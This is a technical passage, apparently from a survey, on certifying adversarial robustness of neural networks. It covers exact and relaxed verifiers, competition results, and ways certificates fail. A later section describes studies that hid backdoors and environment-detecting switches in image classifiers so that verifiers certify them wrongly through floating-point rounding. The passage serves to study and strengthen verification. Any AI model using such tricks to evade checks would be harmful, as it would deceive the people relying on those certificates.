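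The Lipschitz bound did well here, despite failing on ordinary networks, because Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks to have small layer-by-layer Lipschitz bounds. Without retraining, the certified distances would have been too small for a useful comparison. The results therefore don't show how SDP-CROWN would do on an ordinary network of this size. On a small MNIST network at radius 1.0, slower methods certified more images. SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% in 2.5 seconds per image, while the low-rank semidefinite method certified 53% in about 20 minutes per image, with an upper limit of 54%.

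An evaluator can combine verifiers because each certificate is valid by itself. The best lower bound for an input is the largest one that any sound verifier has proved. Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, first run the verifier that needs the least computation, then pass on only the inputs it can't certify. In one MNIST test, a linear method followed by a semidefinite one took 72 minutes, compared with 156 for the semidefinite one alone. The combination also certified 36% of inputs instead of 22%, because the semidefinite solver failed to converge on some inputs that the linear method had certified easily.

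### CLEVER estimates the slope by sampling

For networks too large for these proofs, Weng and colleagues proposed a score called CLEVER, in the paper that proved the Lipschitz bound above. CLEVER divides the margin by an estimate of the steepest slope near the input. For each rival class, it works as follows:

1. Choose 1,024 random points in a ball of radius R around the input, and compute the dual norm of the margin's gradient at each.
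2. Keep the largest of the 1,024 values.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a highest possible value, which serves as the estimate of the Lipschitz constant.
5. Divide the margin by the estimate, and report the result or R, whichever is smaller.

Step 4 relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the rescaled maximum of many independent samples converges to a stable distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The reverse Weibull is the family with a finite upper bound, so it suits slopes that can't exceed some limit. In a standard statistical test, it was consistent with the maxima for nearly all the images. The method needs 512,000 gradients per rival class but works on any network that has gradients, including ImageNet classifiers.

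On the three-layer MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer, the average CLEVER score was 0.039, which is closer to the exact average of 0.068 than Fast-Lin's 0.023. But a certificate has to be right for every input, and for some ImageNet images the CLEVER score was larger than the size of an adversarial change that an attack had already found. If the samples miss the part of the ball where the function is steepest, the estimated slope is too low and the estimated distance too high. The fitted curve can correct for this only if the unsampled slopes follow the same pattern as the sampled ones.

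CLEVER can overestimate the distance, as a small change to the example network shows. Suppose two more ReLUs make the margin drop by 2 as x1 rises from 0.3 to 0.3000001. The true ℓ∞ distance is now 0.3. The chance that any of 512,000 random points in the square of radius 1 lands in this narrow strip is under 3%. If none does, the largest sampled slope is still 1.5, and CLEVER estimates a distance of about 0.67. The certified methods all account for the strip because they use the network's weights.

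Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, made the general objection that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He argued that masked gradients mislead CLEVER as well as attacks, so CLEVER doesn't solve the problem of relying on attacks. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that the score uses logits, which avoids the vanishing gradients of a saturated output, and that many random points are likely to fall outside a small masked region. It accepted that steps without a useful derivative, such as rounding the input, remained a concern. These arguments suggest that the estimate will be reasonable in many cases, but they don't make it a lower bound.

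## Computing the exact distance

On the example network, the best attacks find an ℓ∞ change of size 1, but linear relaxation proves only that the distance is at least 0.70. Exact methods close such gaps by splitting the problem into cases according to which ReLUs are active, as in the hand calculation for that network.

That calculation had only four cases, with ℓ∞ distances of 2, 1, 1 and 4/3, and the smallest of these gives ε* = 1. But a network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so an exact method must rule out many of them at once.

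### Reluplex

Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, extends the simplex method to networks with ReLUs. The simplex method is a standard algorithm for linear programs, which are problems made up of linear equations and inequalities. Reluplex treats the input z and the output y of each ReLU as separate variables and lets them disagree at first. To decide whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius, it works as follows:

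1. Find values that satisfy all the linear constraints. These are the equations of each layer, the limits on the input, and the condition that a rival class scores at least as high as the predicted one.
2. Choose a ReLU for which y differs from max(0, z), and change one of the two so that they agree.
3. Repair any linear constraint that this change broke, then return to step 2.
4. If the same ReLU keeps needing repair, split the problem into a case where it is active and a case where it is inactive.
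5. Stop when every ReLU agrees, which gives an adversarial example, or when the constraints contradict each other in every case, which proves that none exists.

On the example network with radius 1, step 1 might give x = (0, 0), z1 = z2 = −0.5 and y1 = y2 = 0.5. The margin is then 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, as required, but both ReLUs should output 0. Repairing these values can lead to x = (1, 1), where z1 = y1 = 1.5, z2 = −0.5 and y2 = 0. All the constraints now hold, so (1, 1) is a real adversarial example. At any radius below 1, the search would end in contradictions.

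Reluplex splits a ReLU only when repairs fail, so it may never have to split most of them. It returns a yes/no answer for a given distance, so finding the minimal distance requires bisection. It also handles only linear constraints, which can describe a ball in ℓ∞ or ℓ1 but not in ℓ2, where the ball is round.

### A program that minimises the distance

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues used one in their verifier, MIPVerify, with a binary variable a for each unstable ReLU. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, four inequalities describe it exactly:

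- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

The second and fourth inequalities force y to equal z when a = 1, and the first and third force y to be 0 when a = 0. Stable ReLUs need no binary variable.

The solver can then minimise the distance directly, without bisection. For the example network in ℓ∞, the whole program is:

```
minimise t
subject to
    −t ≤ x1 ≤ t,   −t ≤ x2 ≤ t
    z1 = x1 + x2 − 0.5
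    z2 = x1 − x2 − 0.5
    the four inequalities for (z1, y1, a1) and for (z2, y2, a2)
    1 + 0.5·x1 − y1 − y2 ≤ 0
    a1 and a2 are 0 or 1
```

In ℓ1, the objective is the sum of the absolute changes, which takes one extra variable per input to encode. In ℓ2, the objective is quadratic, so the problem is of a type that is harder to solve.

A solver starts by letting the binary variables a1 and a2 take any value between 0 and 1. Solving this looser problem gives a lower bound on the distance, because it allows every solution that the original problem allows. The solver then fixes the variables to 0 or 1 one at a time, and the bound rises.

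How fast the lower bound rises depends on l and u, which depend on how far the input may move. If the only known adversarial example is (−2, 0), the program must search the square of radius 2, where z1 and z2 both range from −4.5 to 3.5. If an attack has found (1, 1), radius 1 is enough, and z1 and z2 range only from −2.5 to 1.5. The table shows the effect on the lower bound.

| Variables fixed | Bound when searching radius 2 | Bound when searching radius 1 |
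|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| a1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a1 and a2 | 1 | 1 |

Two optimization programs can have the same solution but take very different amounts of time to solve. *FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite such programs and kept the versions that a commercial solver finished fastest. One test problem was to find the smallest ℓ1 change that makes a network predict a chosen wrong class. The networks had 40 inputs, 160 ReLUs and 20 classes, and each input could be changed to any value between 0 and 1. With the original program, the solver finished 71 of 100 cases within ten minutes each on a single processor thread. With the best rewritten program, it finished 86, and the average time fell from 70 seconds to 21.

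The starting program used one large constant for each ReLU, while the rewritten program used separate values of l and u and split each input change into an upward and a downward part. But Tjeng and colleagues had already used separate values in 2017, so some of the improvement only makes up for a weak starting point. Adding the triangle relaxation's inequalities to the starting program helped much less, with 73 cases solved.

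### Searching outward from the input

GeoCert, by Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), instead explores the flat-sided regions on which the network is linear, one for each on/off pattern of the ReLUs. It starts in the region that contains the input and keeps a list of two kinds of surface: borders with regions it hasn't entered yet, and pieces of the decision boundary. At each step it takes the surface on the list that is nearest to the input. If that surface is a border, GeoCert enters the region behind it and adds the surfaces found there. If it is a piece of the decision boundary, GeoCert stops, because it has already explored everything closer.

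From the origin of the example network, the search in ℓ∞ goes like this:

1. In the starting region, neither ReLU is active. The list contains the decision boundary at distance 2 and two borders at distance 0.25.
2. GeoCert crosses both borders. Each of the new regions has a piece of the decision boundary at distance 1 and a border at distance 0.5 with the region where both ReLUs are active.
3. GeoCert enters that last region, which adds a piece of the decision boundary at distance 4/3.
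4. The nearest surface left is the decision boundary at distance 1, so ε* = 1.

The same search works in ℓ2, where the borders are at distances 0.354 and 0.5 and the nearest point on the decision boundary is (4/3, 0). The exact distance is therefore 1.333, and the lower bound from SDP-CROWN is 1.323.

If we stop GeoCert early, the distance to the nearest surface on the list is a valid lower bound. Running an attack first reduces the work, because GeoCert can ignore every surface further away than a known adversarial example. GeoCert's weakness is that the number of regions can be enormous, even inside a small ball, when the network has hundreds of inputs. It also has to solve an optimisation problem to find the distance to each surface.

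LayerCert, by Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), reduces that work in networks with several layers. The ReLUs of the first layer divide the input space with flat cuts, and the ReLUs of the second layer divide each resulting piece further. LayerCert goes through the first-layer pieces in order of distance and examines the finer divisions of a piece only when necessary. If a relaxation proves that the prediction can't change anywhere in a first-layer piece, LayerCert skips all the regions inside it. The example network has only one layer of ReLUs, so it has no finer divisions to skip.

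### Tightening the limit during the search

Bisection with a verifier repeats a lot of work. Queries at radii 0.85 and 0.925, for example, often split the same ReLUs and rule out the same cases. MarabouOpt, by Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), extends Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, to minimise the distance in a single search. Whenever it finds an adversarial example, it searches the remaining cases only for closer ones.

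Suppose the search begins with the case where neither ReLU of the example network is active. It finds (−2, 0) and sets the distance limit to 2. The case with only the first ReLU active gives (1, 1), which lowers the limit to 1. Neither of the other two cases has an adversarial example closer than 1, so each case's constraints are contradictory under this limit and the search ends. Mixed-integer solvers also use their best known solution as a limit. Strong and colleagues found that MarabouOpt was faster than bisection with Marabou, while MIPVerify was faster on some problems and slower on others.

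### Branch and bound in α,β-CROWN

The strongest current verifiers answer the yes/no question with branch and bound. This is an exact search that splits a problem into cases, computes a bound for each, and discards those that cannot contain an adversarial example:

```
VERIFY(x, ε):
    cases ← {the whole ball, with no ReLU fixed}
    while any cases are left:
        take one case out of the list
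        bound, point ← lower bound on the margin, and where it is reached
        if bound > 0:                          # nothing to find here
            continue
        if the real network flips at point:
            return point                       # adversarial example
        choose an unstable ReLU
        add the case where it is active and the case where it is inactive
    return "robust"
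```

When every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the bound can be exact. If an exact bound is zero or less, the input that attains it is a real adversarial example, so the search always ends.

On the example network, the bounds for a radius ε between about 0.7 and 1 are as follows.

| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Certifies up to |
|---|---|---|
| nothing fixed | 1.75 − 2.5ε | 0.70 |
| first inactive | 1.25 − 1.5ε | 0.83 |
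| first active | 2 − 2.5ε | 0.80 |
| neither active | 1 − 0.5ε | 2 |
| first only | 1.5 − 1.5ε | 1 |
| second only | 1.5 − 1.5ε | 1 |
| both active | 2 − 1.5ε | 4/3 |

A radius is safe only if it is safe in every case. Splitting the first ReLU therefore raises the certified radius from 0.70 to 0.80, and splitting both ReLUs raises it to 1, the true distance.

The number of cases depends on the radius. At 0.75, one split is enough, and the verifier computes three bounds. At 0.82, the case with the first ReLU inactive has a positive bound of 0.02, so only the other case needs a second split, and the verifier computes five bounds. At 0.9, both cases need another split, and the total is seven. As the radius approaches ε*, the margin shrinks, so a smaller relaxation error can make the bound negative, and the verifier usually has to split more often.

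The verifier can certify 0.80 only if it uses the constraint added by the split. If the first ReLU is active, then z1 ≥ 0, which also limits z2. If the verifier kept the old range for z2, it would still certify only 0.70 in that case.

The β in α,β-CROWN refers to the way it uses such conditions. To find the highest possible z2 when z1 ≥ 0, the verifier may add β·z1 for any β of at least zero, since that can only raise the result. With β = 1,

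z2 + z1 = 2·x1 − 1 ≤ 2ε − 1,

while the limit without the split was 2ε − 0.5. In the same way, z2 − z1 = −2·x2 raises the lower limit from −2ε − 0.5 to −2ε. These two changes increase the certified radius in the active case from 0.70 to 0.80. Any β of at least zero gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune β with gradient steps, just as α-CROWN tunes the slopes of its lower lines. This needs no linear-programming solver, and a graphics processor can bound many cases at once.

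α,β-CROWN's developers describe several additions in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Cutting planes are extra inequalities that tighten the bounds further. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, using the l and u that α-CROWN computes. Clip-and-Verify, a method added in 2025, removes the parts of a case it has already proved safe and tightens the ranges of the ReLU inputs in the rest. On one controller-stability problem, it reduced both the problem size and the running time by more than half.

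Other verifiers split or search differently. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers to record each combination of on/off states that leads to a contradiction and avoid that combination in later cases. PyRAT splits input ranges for small networks and ReLUs for large ones.

Splitting inputs can work well when there are only a few of them. On the example network, cutting the square in half along x2 = 0 raises the certified radius from 0.70 to 0.85, more than splitting one ReLU does. But an image has thousands of inputs, and halving the range of one pixel changes very little. Splitting ReLUs also ends once all of them are fixed, whereas an input range can be halved forever.

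### How attacks and proofs help each other

Suppose we want the distance on the example network to within 0.01. Bisection from the range 0 to 2 takes eight queries to an exact verifier. If an attack has already found an adversarial example at distance 1 and a relaxation has certified that none exists within 0.70, bisection takes five queries, at 0.85, 0.925, 0.963, 0.981 and 0.991. The verifier finds no adversarial example within any of these distances, so the minimal distance is between 0.991 and 1.

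If we trust the attack, we can do better by first querying a radius of 0.99. If the verifier finds no adversarial example within that radius, the distance is between 0.99 and 1, and we have needed only one query. If it finds one, the distance to that example becomes the new upper bound. But queries just below the true distance tend to be the slowest, and the verifier may run out of time. We are then left with a gap between the largest certified radius and the upper bound, instead of an exact distance.

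Attacks can also benefit from an unfinished proof. At radius 0.8, before any split, the relaxation of the example network has its lowest margin all along the right-hand edge of the square, so it doesn't single out a corner. Once a split fixes the first ReLU as active, the lowest point is the corner (0.8, 0.8). The real margin there is 0.3, so this corner isn't an adversarial example, but an ℓ∞ attack that starts from it reaches (1, 1) in one step, whereas the attack from the origin went left to (−2, 0).

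### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that the yes/no question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is an adversarial example. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and nobody knows a fast algorithm that solves every instance of one. A "no" answer has no such short proof in general, which is one reason certificates are harder to produce than attacks.

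The usual way to prove such a result is to turn a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and solving it means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. A fast exact verifier would therefore solve these puzzles quickly too.

Soltanalian (2026) proved in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that adding a little random noise to a network's weights does not guarantee that exact verification becomes easy. Such noise would help if hard networks of this kind depended on precisely chosen weights. It does help the simplex method, which is slow on some carefully constructed linear programs but fast on average after small random changes to them.

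The proof builds a network with four ReLUs for each clause. Each variable of the formula becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Three ReLUs subtract ½ from the truth values of the clause's three parts, and each has an output weight of ⅔. The fourth subtracts ⅓ from the average of the three truth values and has an output weight of −1. If k of the parts are true, with k at least 1, the clause adds

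k/3 − (k − 1)/3 = 1/3

to the output. If none is true, it adds 0. Soltanalian also proved that inputs between 0 and 1 never do better than rounding them to true or false. The highest possible output is therefore one third of the largest number of clauses that can hold together.

The next step uses the known result that 3-SAT is NP-hard even when we know that either all m clauses can be satisfied together or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. The network's highest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between these two values is m/60 from each.

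Soltanalian then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. The total effect of the noise grows with m, but so does the distance to the threshold. The probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for the 64 or more clauses that the proof assumes. A verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every original network, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for 3-SAT and every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists, and the theorem assumes that it doesn't.

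The theorem applies even to networks with one hidden layer in which each ReLU depends on at most three inputs. But it concerns noise of one fixed size and networks designed to be hard to verify. As Soltanalian notes, it doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, or that noise can't help a particular verifier.

Some verifiers can solve moderately sized logic puzzles written as ReLU networks. One VNN-COMP 2025 benchmark consisted of 100 random 3-SAT formulas in this form, with up to 100 variables and five clauses per variable. Three of the seven verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100.

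### The size of problem that verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers and the best source on what they can do. Its problems are yes/no questions, such as whether any change within a fixed radius alters the prediction for one image. A benchmark is a set of related questions whose time limits total at most six hours. The organisers run all the verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost.

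A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores 0. If verifiers disagree, the one that reports an adversarial example must supply it, and the organisers check it by running the network. The verifier with the most points on each benchmark gets a score of 100, and the others get scores in proportion to their points, so a benchmark with 12 questions counts as much as one with 1,080.

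The 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. A benchmark joined the regular track if at least half of the participants voted to include it. α,β-CROWN came first in the regular track with 1,566.9 out of 1,600 points, solving 2,575 of about 2,700 questions. NeuralSAT followed with 1,430.2 points and PyRAT with 1,228.4. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on selected benchmarks from both tracks.

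| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Questions | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| CORA (small images) | 784 or 3,072 | 0.6 or 1.1 million | 180 | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
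| Vision transformers | 3,072 | about 70,000 | 200 | 62.5% |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

Progress has been clearest on ACAS Xu, a set of networks with 300 ReLUs each that advise aircraft how to turn. When researchers first verified these networks, a query could take from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three verifiers solved all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

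The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its questions allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves few unstable ReLUs. The CIFAR-100 networks were easier to verify than ordinary networks of their size because they were trained with CROWN's bounds. But the organisers left out the test images that CROWN alone could certify, so the solved share understates how many ordinary test images α,β-CROWN could handle. The vision transformers are tiny, and their questions allow changes of only 1/255 per pixel, but these networks contain nonlinear steps other than ReLUs, and their benchmark left out images that were easy to certify or attack.

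The Relusplitter benchmark contains networks rewritten so that stable ReLUs become unstable while every input still gives the same output. This makes the proof harder without changing the minimal distance. The benchmark also includes some of the original networks. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the benchmark's questions, and PyRAT, in second place, solved 35%.

The 2026 competition took place in Lisbon in July. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 verifiers took part and that there were 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, with 3,618 questions in total. The vision transformers and VGG16 moved from the extended track to the regular one. The scoring stayed the same, and α,β-CROWN won again.

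A new verifier called vibecheck came second, ahead of PyRAT and NeuralSAT. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines mixed-integer programming, tuned slopes like those of α-CROWN, and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Stony Brook's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh.

SuperSimple, which Kaulen wrote as a baseline, finished ninth. It runs PGD to look for an adversarial example, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits the problem into cases. It still beat four other entries, so an attack followed by a fast relaxation is a sensible first attempt on a new network before any exact search.

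Each of these results is for a single radius, but computing an exact distance may require checking several, some of them close to ε*, where proofs are slowest. Computing exact distances is realistic today for networks with a few hundred ReLUs, although even on the 160-ReLU networks of Yuan and colleagues, 14 of 100 cases were unfinished after ten minutes. For image classifiers with millions of parameters, verifiers can often settle a small fixed radius, especially if training has made the network easier to verify.

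## When a proved bound does not hold for the deployed model

Anyone can check an upper bound on ε*(x) by running the classifier on the adversarial input. For a lower bound, a verifier often returns only the answer "robust". Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that this answer gives no way to tell whether the verifier itself is flawed.

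A lower bound can fail in two ways. The verifier may compute an incorrect bound because of a bug or its own rounding errors. Or the bound may hold for the network as a mathematical function but not for the deployed program, which computes something slightly different.

### How the program differs from the function

Most proofs treat a network's weights and inputs as real numbers, whose sum is the same in any order. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so they round most results. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so it can represent 2²⁴ (about 17 million) and 2²⁴ + 2, but not 2²⁴ + 1.

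Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ as an example. Evaluated from left to right, it equals 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. The order also matters, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 equals 1 in both.

Suppose we add a unit d to the example network that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, and change the margin from g to g + 2d − 2. In exact arithmetic d = 1, so the margin is still g and the ℓ∞ distance from the origin is still 1. A verifier can correctly prove this. But in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic d = 0, so the margin at the origin is −1, and the network predicts class B on the unperturbed input.

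Ordinary networks don't contain such a unit, but each of their neurons adds up many products. The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and the batch size, which is the number of inputs processed together. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *TAO* that even repeated runs on one graphics processor can give slightly different outputs. In transformers, they found the rounding errors of single operations were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the guaranteed worst case. A proof that covers the worst case must therefore allow for much larger errors than usually occur.

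Verifiers also round their calculations. MIPVerify uses a commercial solver that works in 64-bit floating point, and Szász and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN ignores rounding errors when it computes its bounds.

### The first false certificates

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs that MIPVerify wrongly certified as robust. They used small adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ radii of 0.1 and 2/255 respectively. They dimmed a test image until MIPVerify only just certified it as robust. Then they took the input within the radius that was closest to being misclassified and randomly changed each pixel by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷, looking for a change that flipped the real network's prediction.

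Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each dataset on five of PyTorch's methods for computing convolutions, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The method with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82. CROWN was safer because its bounds are looser. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard could still fool CROWN by designing a network for the purpose.

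In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) hid a backdoor in a network that changed the prediction when the input contained a particular trigger. The verifier missed the backdoor because of rounding errors in a mixed-integer solver. When Szász and colleagues repeated this attack, it fooled MIPVerify and two other verifiers, but not the 64-bit versions of β-CROWN.

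### One network with two accuracies

Szász and colleagues asked whether a verifier that handled its own rounding correctly would be safe. They started with an MNIST network with two convolutional layers and a 100-neuron layer, trained to be provably robust at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The exact verifiers certified it as robust for 97 of the first 100 test images.

They then added a detector neuron, similar to the unit d above, and a switch. When the detector's output shows that the network is running in the targeted computing environment, the switch moves every class's score to the next class, whatever the input, so the network gets almost every image wrong. The table shows the test accuracy of two such networks.

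| Network | Run in 32-bit | Run in 64-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Built to fail in 32-bit | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Built to fail in 64-bit | 98.11% | 0.11% |

Three more networks depend on the order of addition. The detector in the third adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number, then subtracts it. The total is 512, but if the huge number comes first, rounding removes each 1 as it is added and the total is 0.

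Szász and colleagues ran these three networks in eight environments that differed in software library (one of two), processor (CPU or GPU), and batch size (one or ten images). With PyTorch on the GPU, the first network's accuracy was 0.11% for single images and 98.11% for batches of ten.

They also tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including MIPVerify, β-CROWN and DeepPoly. A configuration passed if it certified none of the 100 images as robust.

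| Network | Environments where it failed | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 32-bit or 64-bit, by design | 0 of 10 |
| Order 1 | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order 2 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

On the precision networks, the verifiers declared 94 to 97 of the 100 images robust, as they had for the original network. MIPVerify and MN-BaB passed on Order 1 by luck, because their own software added the numbers in an order that triggered the switch.

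Verifiers such as DeepPoly round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but this outward rounding didn't prevent these failures. A verifier that computes (1 + 1) + 2²⁴ gets exactly 2²⁴ + 2, so it has nothing to round and its interval is a single point. A 32-bit program that adds the same numbers as (2²⁴ + 1) + 1 gets 2²⁴, which is outside that interval. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds do cover the deployed result if the program always adds in one fixed order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover the worst order, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

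Szász and colleagues tested the nine 64-bit configurations on the network built to fail in 32-bit. The configurations' answers were true of the mathematical function, because the detector gives the same result in exact arithmetic as in 64-bit. They tested the 32-bit version of β-CROWN on the network built to fail in 64-bit. That network also fails in exact arithmetic, so β-CROWN's "robust" answers were false even for the mathematical function. The misbehaviour of Order 3 did not appear in any environment tested. Szász and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors' enormous weights are easy to spot, although an attacker could spread them over several layers. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about what the supplier of a network could hide from a verifier, but little evidence about how often ordinary networks fail.

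### Test problems with known answers

A verifier's false "robust" answers can go unnoticed on ordinary benchmarks. VNN-COMP penalises wrong answers heavily, but a false "robust" is detected only if another tool finds an adversarial input. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces VeriStress-GT, which generates problems whose answers are known in advance.

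It builds them in nine ways. One adds a first stage that gives the same output for every input within the radius. For example, the function t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b) equals t whenever x is between a and b. The prediction then can't change, whatever follows this stage, but a verifier may still have difficulty proving this if the rest of the network is large. Another gives the network a concave margin, so the margin is lowest at a corner of the ball, as in the hand calculation for the example network. A third computes the exact ℓ∞ distance with the mixed-integer method and sets the radius to a chosen fraction of it, such as 0.9 or 0.999.

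Troxell and colleagues gave 225 of these problems to five verifiers, with a limit of ten minutes each. The correct answer was always "robust".

| Verifier | "Robust" | "Not robust" (false) | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

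They attribute many of the eight false answers to numerical tolerances. Using a radius of 0.999 times the exact distance caused some of them. On the example network, the lowest margin within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.999 is 0.0015. Multiplying all the scores by 0.0001 changes no predictions but reduces this margin to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. A solver that treats anything below 10⁻⁶ as zero would then report an adversarial input that doesn't exist.

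Some of the known answers are less certain than others. Most follow from a short proof, but the 31 exact distances come from a numerical solver. The final check for another 22 problems, which use polynomial networks, was a numerical search from 50 starting points. Still, the solver would have to be wrong by 0.1% to explain a false answer at 0.999 of the exact distance, which seems unlikely on networks with only 50 inputs.

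A separate test with radii larger than the exact distance exposed a more dangerous error, in which one widely used verifier sometimes reported "robust" when an adversarial input existed. A preliminary step checked the rival classes one at a time but returned only the last result. Suppose the network predicts "cat", and "dog" can win within the radius but "ship" can't. If the verifier checked "ship" last, it reported the image as robust. Troxell and colleagues withheld the verifier's name to keep their paper anonymous during peer review. The verifier's developers have since fixed the bug.

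### Checking the verifier's answer

Replaying an adversarial input exposes any false "not robust" answer and takes only one prediction. The replay should use the deployed program, with its usual precision, hardware and batch size. Otherwise, the input may flip the prediction on the tester's computer but not in the deployed system.

A "robust" answer needs a proof that another program can check. Isac and colleagues added such proofs to Marabou using Farkas' lemma. By this lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by suitable constants and add them up to get an obvious contradiction.

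In the example network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.9, if only the first ReLU is active, an adversarial input would need x1 ≤ 0.9, x2 ≤ 0.9 and 0.5·x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5. Adding half of the first inequality to the second gives 0.5·x1 + x2 ≤ 1.35, which contradicts the third. The verifier only has to record the multipliers ½, 1 and 1, and the checker repeats the addition. The other three cases have similar contradictions. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, Isac and colleagues could almost always produce a proof, with little extra computation.

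We still have to trust the checker, but it can be a much simpler program than the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying a mature verifier directly as close to infeasible. Marabou's first checker was part of Marabou. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a separate checker that uses exact arithmetic and is simple enough to verify formally. This design makes it slower, so users can choose faster data structures that lack a correctness proof, or let the checker accept parts of a proof unchecked. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that a standard checking algorithm would allow independent versions in several programming languages.

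A proof checker would have caught the bug that VeriStress-GT exposed, because a complete proof needs a contradiction for every rival class. But Isac and colleagues' method works only for simplex-based verifiers, and it doesn't cover rounding in the deployed program. An exact checker would correctly accept a proof for the example network with the extra unit d, even though that network fails in 32-bit arithmetic.

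### Proofs that cover the deployed arithmetic

One option is to verify the program's code, including each rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general software verifiers on this task and warns that they don't scale well to large networks. Its benchmark includes networks with up to 170,000 parameters, but the verifiers solved few of the problems.

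A less expensive option is to prove a bound for the exact function and then subtract the largest possible rounding error. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does this for the ℓ2 norm. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin, the deployed network is robust at radius ε when

margin at x > L·ε + E₁ + E₂,

where E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other input in the ball. On the example network, the margin at the origin is 1 and L is 1.5, so without rounding the certified distance is 0.667. If E₁ and E₂ were both 0.01, it would fall to 0.98/1.5 = 0.653.

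Murray measured the effect on networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic. The table shows the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic to get a tighter bound on the rounding errors.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
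| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

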